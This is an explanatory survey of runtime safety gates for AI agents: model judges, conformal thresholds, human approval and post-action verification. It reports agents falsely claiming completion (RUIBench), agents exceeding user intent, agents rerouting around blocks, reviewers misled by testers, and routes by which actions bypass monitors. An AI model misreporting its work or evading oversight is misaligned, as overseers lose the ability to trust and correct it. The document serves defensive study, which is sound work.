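A gate can check an email's recipient against a list, but a model or a person has to read the text to decide whether it reveals something private, and either may be wrong. Ray's theorem about which rules a gate can enforce assumes that these judgments are always correct. When they can be wrong, a gate can usually only keep violations rare.

### Two kinds of error

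A model acting as a judge typically gives each proposed call a score for how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks every call whose score reaches a threshold θ. Two numbers describe the gate's mistakes:

- The *miss rate*, β, is the share of violating calls that the gate allows.
- The *false-block rate*, α, is the share of acceptable calls that the gate blocks.

Lowering θ reduces misses but blocks more acceptable calls. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best possible trade-off in 1933. If x is everything the judge can observe about a call, the best rule blocks the call when

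P(x | violation) / P(x | acceptable)

is above a cutoff, and may have to decide at random when the ratio equals the cutoff.

Suppose a judge knows only whether an email has an attachment. Attachments appear in 80% of the emails that reveal something private and 10% of the acceptable ones. Blocking every email with an attachment gives a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 10%. To halve the miss rate, the gate would also have to block half of the emails without attachments, chosen at random, and the false-block rate would rise to 55%.

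The lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate forms a curve, or frontier. Ray points out that no prompt, threshold or combination of models can get below it using the same information. An owner therefore needs to know the false-block rate at the miss rate they can tolerate, which a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show.

More information can lower the curve if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that reads only the calls can't tell them apart better than chance. When the judges could also read where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56%, and a half-billion-parameter model stayed at 50%.

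*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) measured the trade-off for a gate that checks commands, file operations and web requests. The gate has 170 fixed rules and can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or refer it to a person. In a second version, a language model also judges every action that the rules don't block, and the stricter verdict applies.

| Test set | Gate | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
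|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios | Rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 300 scenarios | Rules and model | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| 630 scenarios | Rules only | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| 630 scenarios | Rules and model | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The flagged actions include warnings, so not all of them were false blocks. A second judge that can only make verdicts stricter can't add misses, so the size of the change is more informative than its direction. Many of the extra flags were for routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because the model had no information about the project. Yang had also added rules after seeing which of the 630 scenarios the gate missed, so the rules would probably do worse on new scenarios.

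Yang recommends the second version for irreversible operations, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary refusal. In a small trial, consulting the model only when the rules were inconclusive kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the additional flags. If the model can't be reached, the gate refers the action to a person.

### Risk over a whole task

Misses add up over a long task, much as broken rules did in Bhardwaj's calculation. Suppose a task has H calls, each call has a probability q of being a violation, and the gate misses a violation with probability β. If the calls are independent, the probability of at least one missed violation is

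R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With a miss rate of 5%, one call in ten violating the rule and 100 calls, this is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^100 = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

So a judge that catches 95% of violations still lets at least one through in about 39% of tasks. To reduce that to 1% of tasks, the judge would have to miss only about 0.1% of violations.

Violations are probably much rarer than one call in ten for most agents, but the judge's errors probably aren't independent. If a certain kind of email always fools the judge, the misses will be concentrated in fewer tasks, each of which may contain many. An agent that keeps rewording a blocked request also gives the judge several chances to make the same mistake.

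### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

If an owner wants a miss rate of at most 5%, conformal prediction finds a threshold that achieves it without assuming anything about how good the judge is. The judge scores n known violations, and the owner sorts the scores from lowest to highest.

If the next violation comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among their scores. The owner sets θ to the k-th lowest example score, so the new violation has at most a k/(n + 1) chance of scoring below θ and getting through. For a target miss rate δ, the owner uses the largest whole number k that is no greater than (n + 1)δ. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

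The result guarantees that the gate misses at most 5% of new violations, averaged over many possible sets of examples. One unlucky set of 99 emails can still produce a threshold that misses more. The guarantee also covers only violations like those in the examples, and it doesn't limit false blocks.

With too few examples, the method blocks every call. For 18 examples and a 5% target, (n + 1)δ is 0.95, so k is 0 and no score is low enough to serve as the threshold. Blocking every call meets the target because no bad call gets through, but it also makes the agent useless.

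Long tasks make the shortage of examples worse. To limit the risk over H calls, Ray divides the target by H, which works without assuming that the calls are independent. A 5% limit over 100 calls becomes 0.05% per call, and the owner needs at least 1,999 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks makes the division unnecessary, so 19 labelled tasks could be enough if they resemble the tasks the gate will run on. For irreversible actions, even a few dozen real violations may be more than a company has, and simulated violations may not resemble real ones.

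Ray ran into this shortage with 23 judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.5. They scored 132 instructions from the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo, made up of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Ray repeatedly calibrated on half of the set and tested on the other half. The calibration half had at most 18 violations, one short of the 19 that a 5% target requires, so all 23 gates blocked everything. This would have happened with any judge, so it is not evidence against these models.

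With a 10% target, the gate based on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. The judge saw only the instructions, without the agent's earlier steps, and might do better with the full trace. A better judge can also provide the same guarantee while blocking far fewer acceptable calls. On a separate set of 60 hand-written tool calls with the same 10% target, the false-block rate was 58% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 3% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

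In Ray's tests, altering the text the judges read also raised the miss rate for most of them, and a threshold calibrated on ordinary text doesn't account for that increase.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A replay of recorded runs, such as Waghmare and Sufi's, shows only what the agent did when nothing stopped it. If its action were actually blocked, the agent might give up, ask the user, or look for another way to get the same result.

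Ray proves that no amount of such recordings can establish how well a gate will perform. Two agents can behave identically until they are blocked, after which the first stops safely and the second proposes a new violation. Their recordings and the judge's error rates on them are the same, but only the second agent needs a gate that keeps blocking.

A gate can block fewer acceptable requests, without raising the risk of a violation, if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a two-step example from Ray, a blocked agent tries again, and its second request always gets the same low risk score. After a suspicious first request, 60% of these retries are violations, compared with 2% after a harmless-looking one. To keep the risk of a violation at 5% per task, a gate with one fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.14 acceptable requests per task, while a gate that takes the first request into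 account blocks 0.55.

Ray then ran a live agent on AgentDojo's tasks while an attacker tried to redirect it, with 949 runs for each gate:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

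The stricter gate stopped most of the attacks, largely because it blocked most calls, harmful or not. In 560 of the runs, the agent worked in a simulated office where no attack succeeded even without a gate. There the gate blocked 85% of the calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%, with no benefit. The reduction from the milder gate was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was in place. In a second set of 389 paired runs, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. The milder gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray attributes these added successes to blocks that led the agent to take a different course of action.

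That explanation is plausible, but some of the new attacks are probably noise. On the travel tasks, the milder gate never blocked a call, yet successful attacks rose from eight to nine. The total also changed, from 45 to 38, when the agent was rerun without a gate on the same 389 tasks. Separating the gate's effect from chance would take several runs of each task under each condition.

The agent in these live tests was a small model with 7 billion parameters that completed only a quarter of its tasks, so the results don't predict how a current agent would respond to a block. Good scores on a fixed test set are also weak evidence of how well a gate will work in use. Gemma 2 9B did about as well as any of the 23 judges on the fixed instructions, but in live runs it didn't reliably reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried.

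### Automatic approval in coding agents

Two large laboratories now use model judges in their coding agents in place of many permission prompts to users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage gate. File reads and edits inside the project are not checked. For most other actions, a fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning.

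| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so 17% is about nine misses and the true rate could be quite different. Anthropic accepted more misses to keep interruptions few. An owner might well prefer the fast stage for irreversible actions alone.

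In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. A postcondition such as "nothing is lost that the user wanted to keep" is hard to judge in the same way, because the answer depends on what the user meant.

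The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving these out keeps the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward approval and keeps instructions planted in tool results away from it. But if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether that identifier came from a real query or the model made it up. The identifier check that Sah and colleagues proposed could determine this and pass only its answer to the classifier.

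OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, a separate agent, which rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

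The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees, and their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers also warn that the reviewer wouldn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine.

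### How well people judge

When the gate's result is uncertain, a person usually decides. Both companies' systems return control to a person after repeated blocks, and Claude Code does so after three in a row or 20 in a session. But people miss violations too, and the measurements so far are discouraging.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

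The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

Adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little. A gate that blocks whatever either of two judges rejects misses only the violations that both approve. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Together they would have caught 89.6% of violations, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

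I would be careful with this result because the testers weren't working on their own projects and wouldn't be hurt by a bad approval. Someone whose company depends on a database might read a request to delete it more closely. Anthropic also published the study to support a change in its own product. But the steep drop over a session fits the worry that frequent prompts turn approval into a habit, and the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

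Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the gate off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked larger questions less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap surely exists because people have opinions about plans, and a rejected plan needn't have been dangerous. Still, the gap is some reason to ask a person once about the intended result instead of 50 times about the steps.

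Dangerous actions are rare, which makes the reviewer's job hard even when a good classifier screens actions first. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 checked actions are dangerous, and the classifier has the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage gate. It would stop about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions. If all 48 went to a person, five out of six would be false alarms. Waghmare and Sufi's replay produced far more false alarms, with about 1,900 prompts in about 1,200 harmless runs.

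Several proposals try to reserve people's attention for the few requests that need it. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's documentation for its gate, *Auto-review*, advises users to widen the sandbox to cover routine safe work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve it. Metere proposes that an operator examine each skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, before use. A person must approve every irreversible call from an unexamined skill, but once a trusted signer has vouched for what the skill does, irreversible calls within its declared limits no longer need approval. This would reduce approval prompts, but Metere offers no measurements, and a wrong declaration would let a harmful call through unreviewed.

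### What governments ask for

Official advice nevertheless relies heavily on human approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and they single out actions that are hard to reverse. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for people to review and approve agents' actions.

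The rule about who decides is sound, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. The agencies' examples of actions that call for a checkpoint are harder to apply. They include system resets and the deletion of critical records, which should be rare, but also network egress, meaning any data that leaves the system. For a coding agent that could include every web request, and the resulting stream of approval prompts would create the conditions in which Anthropic's testers did worst. The agencies also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would let an operator reserve human approval for the riskiest few.

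The laboratories' evidence and the official advice conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even when its classifier is running. The study measured people who faced a stream of mostly routine prompts. It did not test reviewers who get one request a week, along with a list of the services that use the volume and the date of its last tested backup. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally planting harmless fake requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many they approve.

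## Confirming afterwards that the result was achieved

A gate's approval shows only that a payment should have the intended result. The service may still carry out half of the request, carry it out twice or never receive it. Even a good gate therefore needs a second check afterwards that reads the system's state, because the tool's reply is poor evidence of what happened.

### The reply and the effect

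Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if its reply faithfully describes the change it made. They list four ways in which real tools fall short:

- *Timeout after dispatch.* The service carries out the request, but the reply never arrives and the agent sees an error.
- *Delayed visibility.* The change happens, but a read shortly afterwards still returns the old state.
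- *Partial success.* The service applies only some of the changes, and may return a success code anyway.
- *Stale conflict.* Another program has changed the record since the agent read it, so the request fails.

ToolGate's postconditions test the returned result, so they inherit whatever is wrong with the reply.

An agent's own report is even weaker evidence. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that control robots, found that Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9%. The agents often had evidence that the claim was false. A fresh model shown only the final images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In most cases the agent had not looked again before reporting.

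### Checking before trying again

An ambiguous error matters most when the agent reacts by repeating the request. Mansoor and colleagues put a wrapper around each tool to handle this:

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same if the request has to be repeated. A service that supports such keys carries out each one at most once.
2. If the reply is clearly a success or a failure, the wrapper accepts it.
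3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and then tests the postcondition. The test only reads, so running it several times can't change anything.
4. If the postcondition is true, the wrapper reports success. If it is false, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If the state is inconclusive, the verdict is "unknown" and the wrapper waits and checks again.

When the attempts run out, the published procedure reports failure, even if the last verdict was "unknown". For a payment, this risks the same double charge as a failed check in ToolGate, so passing the "unknown" on to a person would be safer.

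The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. At the high fault level, a call had a 35% chance of a timeout after dispatch, along with smaller chances of the other faults. Each figure below comes from 25 runs.

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicate effects, without → with wrapper | Tasks completed, without → with wrapper |
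|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% → 0% | 92% → 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% → 16% | 84% → 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% → 20% | 64% → 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% → 16% | 96% → 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% → 20% | 96% → 100% |

Four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant. However, the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit because the prompt instructed the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

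In the customer task at the high fault level, the wrapped agent completed every run, but a fifth of the runs had duplicate effects, even though the task calls for exactly one message. This is probably because the paper's formal postcondition for the task requires an active status and an activation date but doesn't mention messages, so it would hold even if a customer received two welcomes. Adding a frame condition, "and no other message went out", would catch this.

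A separate run of the customer task at the medium fault level compared three arrangements. Retrying without checking completed about 58% of the tasks and produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. Checking and then retrying if necessary completed 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Checking and never retrying gave 80% and 20%. The difference between the last two may be noise, but a retry gives the agent another chance to create a duplicate or hit a new fault.

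### Requests that are still on their way

Mansoor and colleagues attribute the remaining duplicates to checks that read outdated or incomplete state. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a larger study, shows that part of the problem cannot be solved on the agent's side. Li ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and recorded every effect that actually took place.

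Suppose an agent requests a payment, gets a timeout, finds no payment in the ledger and sends the request again. Retrying is correct if the first request was lost, but the customer pays twice if the first request was only delayed.

Li proves that no amount of checking removes this risk when the service doesn't accept keys. Suppose a policy acts only on what it observes and always completes the task within T seconds when the first request was lost. To do this, it must resend the request within T seconds. Now suppose the first request is only delayed and takes effect well after T. Until then, every reply and every read is the same as if the request had been lost, so the policy resends it and the action happens twice.

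Waiting helps if somebody knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of the episodes right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a wrapper that waited up to an hour got only 84% right, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys work much better. If the late original and the repeat carry the same key, the service carries out only one of them, whichever arrives first. Li compared a realistic set of services, where only billing and one social network accepted keys, with a version where every write that needed a key accepted one. These are the shares of episodes with duplicates for four of the models:

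| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It took effect after a delay | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the second. None of the 432 late requests that an agent repeated with the original key produced a duplicate.

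Li tested a version of the wrapper with current models and found almost no benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 got 77% of episodes right with or without it, because strong models already check before they retry. A more elaborate wrapper made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late requests. Told that the wrapper would verify any repeated request, the model referred only 3% of late requests to a person, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate on late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

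Agents caused fewer duplicates on services that offered no way to check whether a write had gone through. The strongest models duplicated 13% of these writes, compared with about 30% of the unkeyed writes they could look up. They usually asked the simulated human operator when they couldn't check, but trusted a lookup when they had one, even though it couldn't show a request still in transit. When agents duplicated an effect, they reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

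Idempotency keys matter most for payments and messages, since repeating a deletion does no further damage. But a key only prevents repetition, so it would not stop a payment to the wrong person.

### Evidence as a condition of finishing

If agents so often report success wrongly, a harness could refuse to accept the report without proof. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should depend on a contract that the harness enforces while the agent runs, rather than on the model's training. One part of the contract blocks dangerous actions, and the other withholds the status "complete" until the trace contains hard evidence, which a deterministic program can check without trusting the model. Examples are a test run or a comparison of files. The model's own explanation is soft evidence and doesn't count.

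To support this, they collected 31 undisputed cases and one disputed case in which an AI system presented its work as correct or finished when it wasn't. They worked out the least evidence that would have exposed each one. Looking up a citation would have been enough in eight cases, capturing a log in another eight and running tests in seven. Five cases called for human approval, three for checking the state of an outside system and one for a screenshot. They also examined 12 agent systems and test harnesses. Eleven record what tools return and nine record changes to files, but only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark, document a rule that makes completion depend on such records.

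In a second audit, researchers classed 40 of 52 publicly reported incidents as fully preventable by a working harness. That number may be too high, because they judged each incident after the fact, when the missing check is easier to identify. They also concede that evidence of completion comes too late to stop a destructive action.

Ng and colleagues argue that a contract needs to cover the effects of an agent's actions, not its thoughts. They are answering the objection that a contract covers only what somebody wrote into it, so training has to handle everything else. A creative task has no checkable standard, but a program can check the recipient and attachments in the call that sends the finished text, and anything without a standard should go to a person.

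This answer is incomplete. A completion check for the PocketOS agent's task would have tested whether staging worked, and it could well have passed even with the production database gone. Unless someone foresaw the question, whether an agent checks which volume a token controls depends on the model. Li's measurements suggest that the relative importance of models and service contracts depends on the type of failure. For failures that a quick read could resolve, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the services' contracts for 30%. For requests that were late or delivered twice, models accounted for 8% and contracts for 81%. Better training helps where good judgement is enough, but it can't make a service accept a key that it doesn't support.

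### Who checks the checker?

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) give the agent no say in whether its own work is done. Each step in their system has a worker, a checker and a fixed limit on attempts. A step is done only when the checker passes it. The checker reads the work itself but never the worker's account of it, and the worker can't modify the checker. The system records each verdict in a log where every entry contains a hash of the one before, which makes later edits detectable.

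The checker can pass the work, reject it or report that it was unable to judge. It must reject the work if the worker's output is missing or unreadable. It can report that it was unable to judge only if the request is malformed or there is a problem with its own reference files. Without this rule, a worker could avoid rejection by producing unreadable output, which would be treated as a technical fault.

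More unusually, the researchers tested their checkers by damaging finished work, in ways that didn't depend on how the checkers worked, and counting how often a checker still passed it. In code they had already reviewed and released, they found 47 checkers that could pass bad work. One, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from its list of genuine cases, so it never examined fake citations to any series of law reports that wasn't on the list.

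Many of these faults follow a pattern called vacuity, in which a check passes because there is nothing to check. The volume contract has the same weakness in Q2, which requires every other volume on the saved list to be unchanged. If the request for that list failed and returned nothing, Q2 is true no matter what the deletion destroys. Self-attestation is a separate fault, in which the party being checked supplies the value that the check relies on. A harness would make this mistake if it asked the agent for the old hashes instead of saving them itself.

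After repairs, the checkers passed none of 209 damaged pieces of work. When the researchers tried new kinds of damage without changing the checkers, the checkers passed 23.3% of the damaged work. The earlier result had mostly shown that the repairs fitted the test. An owner who relies on a postcondition checker should therefore keep testing it on new kinds of failure, because a clean record on old ones is little evidence that it will catch others.

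Hard evidence can be incomplete in the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to preserve database tables' indexes during a migration. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for tables whose keys already had the new form.

### What to do when the check fails

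The right response depends on why the result is missing. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested this on a live storage service spread over several sites. Agents had to copy a file to another site or delete it from every site within 30 seconds. An operator wrote the condition, and a program that the agent couldn't influence read the service's state every three seconds. For a deletion, the program checked that the file's path was gone and that no site still held any of its data.

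Without enforcement, 23 of 56 copying tasks missed the deadline even though the service was healthy. Some agents gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted these calls and reported no problem, but copied nothing.

When the researchers enforced the check, the system's response to a failure depended on the cause. If the agent had made no valid request, the system ran it again with the correct identifier. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the system waited. If the evidence was unclear, it escalated and checked once more. It marked a task that never passed as "unverified" rather than complete. Running the agent again is safe when the task is to copy a file, but when the task is to make a payment, it brings back the risk of paying twice.

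Sometimes the harness has to reverse steps that did succeed. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for this called a saga. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

so that it compensates for the latest completed step first.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the outbound flight, paying any fees, and plans again. It also records which bookings depend on which, and separate agents with short contexts validate the plan. The reported experiments used planning problems, such as rescheduling a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay,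 so they show that outside validation can catch forgotten constraints, but not that compensation works on real bookings. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also objects that SagaLLM relies on model prompts for some of its operations, which exposes them to the same errors that made recovery necessary.

A compensation is itself an action on an outside system. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence. The saga rule also requires knowing which steps took effect. If the train booking timed out but goes through ten minutes later, the traveller has a train ticket to Cologne and no flight to Berlin.

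Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, require an exact undo instead. Their agents repair failures in cloud systems, and the system gives each state a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. Before a repair, the system saves the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and keeps the result only if the severity is no higher than before. A repair that takes the score from 12 to 18 and then down to 9 stays. One that goes from 15 to 24 to 30 gets undone, which returns the score to 15.

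On 13 repair problems with GPT-4o, this arrangement solved nine. Retrying without undoing the failed attempt solved three, and making a single attempt solved two. The sample is small and the model is old, but the difference is large. A plausible reason is that a failed repair usually leaves the system harder to fix.

The guarantee covers only what the score measures. Deleting the only backup of a healthy database raises no alert and takes down no machine, so the severity check would accept it. A separate rule protects the backup by requiring every action to have an undo. STRATUS blocks destructive commands that have none, or replaces them with something recoverable, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where outside systems are involved, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

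*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services would have to accept an identifier for the agent's whole task, pass it on to every service they call, and reverse all the linked effects on request. Few services were built for this. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call rollback the rarest capability in the 435 works they surveyed.

None of these methods helps once an action is final, but a harness can choose the order of the steps. If a job includes one irreversible action, that action should come after every step that might fail, so that the harness can still cancel the other steps if one of them does.

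## Effects the monitor does not see

A monitor bases its verdict on its record of events, which may have gaps. Some effects never pass through the monitor. It records some that it cannot stop, and receives late or inaccurate reports of others. Other effects occur in systems that belong to someone else, or in the minds of people who read what the agent wrote. In all of these cases the monitor can report "condition met", but the report proves less than it seems to.

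### Actions that bypass the gate

A gate can check only the actions that pass through the point where engineers installed it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can become an effect, and eight designs for placing a control. These range from no control at all to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to reach files and the network. For each combination of route and design, the paper derives whether the control would check the action. The table shows four of the designs and leaves out routes where the answer depends on how a company sets up its system.

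| Where the control sits | Routes checked, out of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web-based tool servers | 1 | The full content of each request |
| Gateway that carries all tool-server traffic | 3 | The full content of each request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

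Five routes bypass a monitor placed anywhere above the kernel, so combining several of those placements doesn't cover them either. For example, adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gives the owner more detail about calls the harness already checks, but it covers no new route.

Kernel records cover most of the routes but show little about what an action means. At PocketOS, they could have shown a connection to Railway, but a request to list the volumes would have looked much the same as the request that deleted one. The kernel also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine, and its records don't identify the tool call behind an operation.

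Toyoda and colleagues then tested the designs by replaying a fixed set of 15 actions from a script, without a language model, while a separate kernel sensor recorded what actually happened. A kernel-level control called ActPlane checked seven of the actions, allowing six and blocking one. The other eight bypassed it. A kernel-level control covers an operation only if its designers have attached a check to that kind of operation, so it can cover much less than its position in the kernel would allow. The harness's permission system combined with a gateway also left eight of the 15 unchecked.

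These counts don't estimate coverage for real agents, which may use a very different mix of actions. The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 rest on analysis of the designs. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through a control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

When effects can bypass the gate, "condition met" means only that the checked actions did not break the condition. This weakens frame conditions most, because they are claims about everything the agent might have changed. For example, "nothing outside this folder has changed" becomes "no checked action changed anything outside this folder". A program that compares the files before and after a session can detect changes made by any route, but only after they have happened and only in the files it compares.

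### Events that a gate can observe but not block

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), David Basin and colleagues distinguish controllable events, which a gate can block, from events that it can only observe. A gate can only observe the passage of time and most of what other people do. They show that a gate can enforce a safety property only if every violation happens through an event that the gate can block.

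Two rules about access rights show the difference:

- *The agent never grants access to someone who has left the company.*
- *Nobody who has left the company has access.*

Both rules are safety properties, and a monitor with an up-to-date list of employees can detect every violation of either. A gate can enforce the first rule, because only a grant can break it, but not the second, because an employee with access can break it by resigning. The owner could set every grant to expire on the employee's contract end date, but someone who resigned early would keep access until then. To enforce the second rule, the system that controls access would have to check each person's employment at every login and block the login if the person has left.

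If other people can change the relevant facts, a verdict of "condition met" before an action means only that the action itself will not break the condition. Someone else could still break it a minute later.

One deployment may be able to block an event that another can only observe. A kernel sensor that only records events can show that a program opened a connection, but it can't stop the data from leaving. Because an irreversible action can't be undone once it is reported, owners should ask whether a monitoring product can block actions or only report them.

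### Late, lost and corrupted reports

A monitor often learns about events from messages that other machines send. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats an incomplete stream as complete may miss a violation or report one that never happened. Errors can occur even when no messages are lost. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) points out that delivering the evidence in a different order can change the verdict. For example, if the report of a deletion arrives before the report of its earlier approval, the monitor will report an unauthorised deletion.

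*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) describes four basic faults in a channel, which can lose reports, swap neighbouring ones, repeat them or corrupt them. Each fault undermines different conclusions, as the table shows for a monitor that has finished receiving a session's reports.

| Possible fault | "A backup test succeeded" | "No deletion happened" | "Approval came before the deletion" | "At least two payments went out" |
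|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reports | Reliable | Unreliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| Swapped reports | Reliable | Reliable | Unreliable | Reliable |
| Repeated reports | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Corrupted reports | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Ferguson and colleagues give a general rule for using such evidence. A monitor may conclude that a condition is true only if it is true in every original sequence that the channel could have turned into the reports received. Shields for partial observation work similarly, allowing an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations.

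For corrupted reports, the rule gives an exact number. Suppose the monitor has to establish that an event happened at least k times, and up to l reports may be corrupted. Then it needs

k + l

reports of the event. With fewer, the corrupted reports could account for the difference. If an owner requires one successful backup test before a deletion and allows for two corrupted reports, the gate has to wait for three reports of successful tests.

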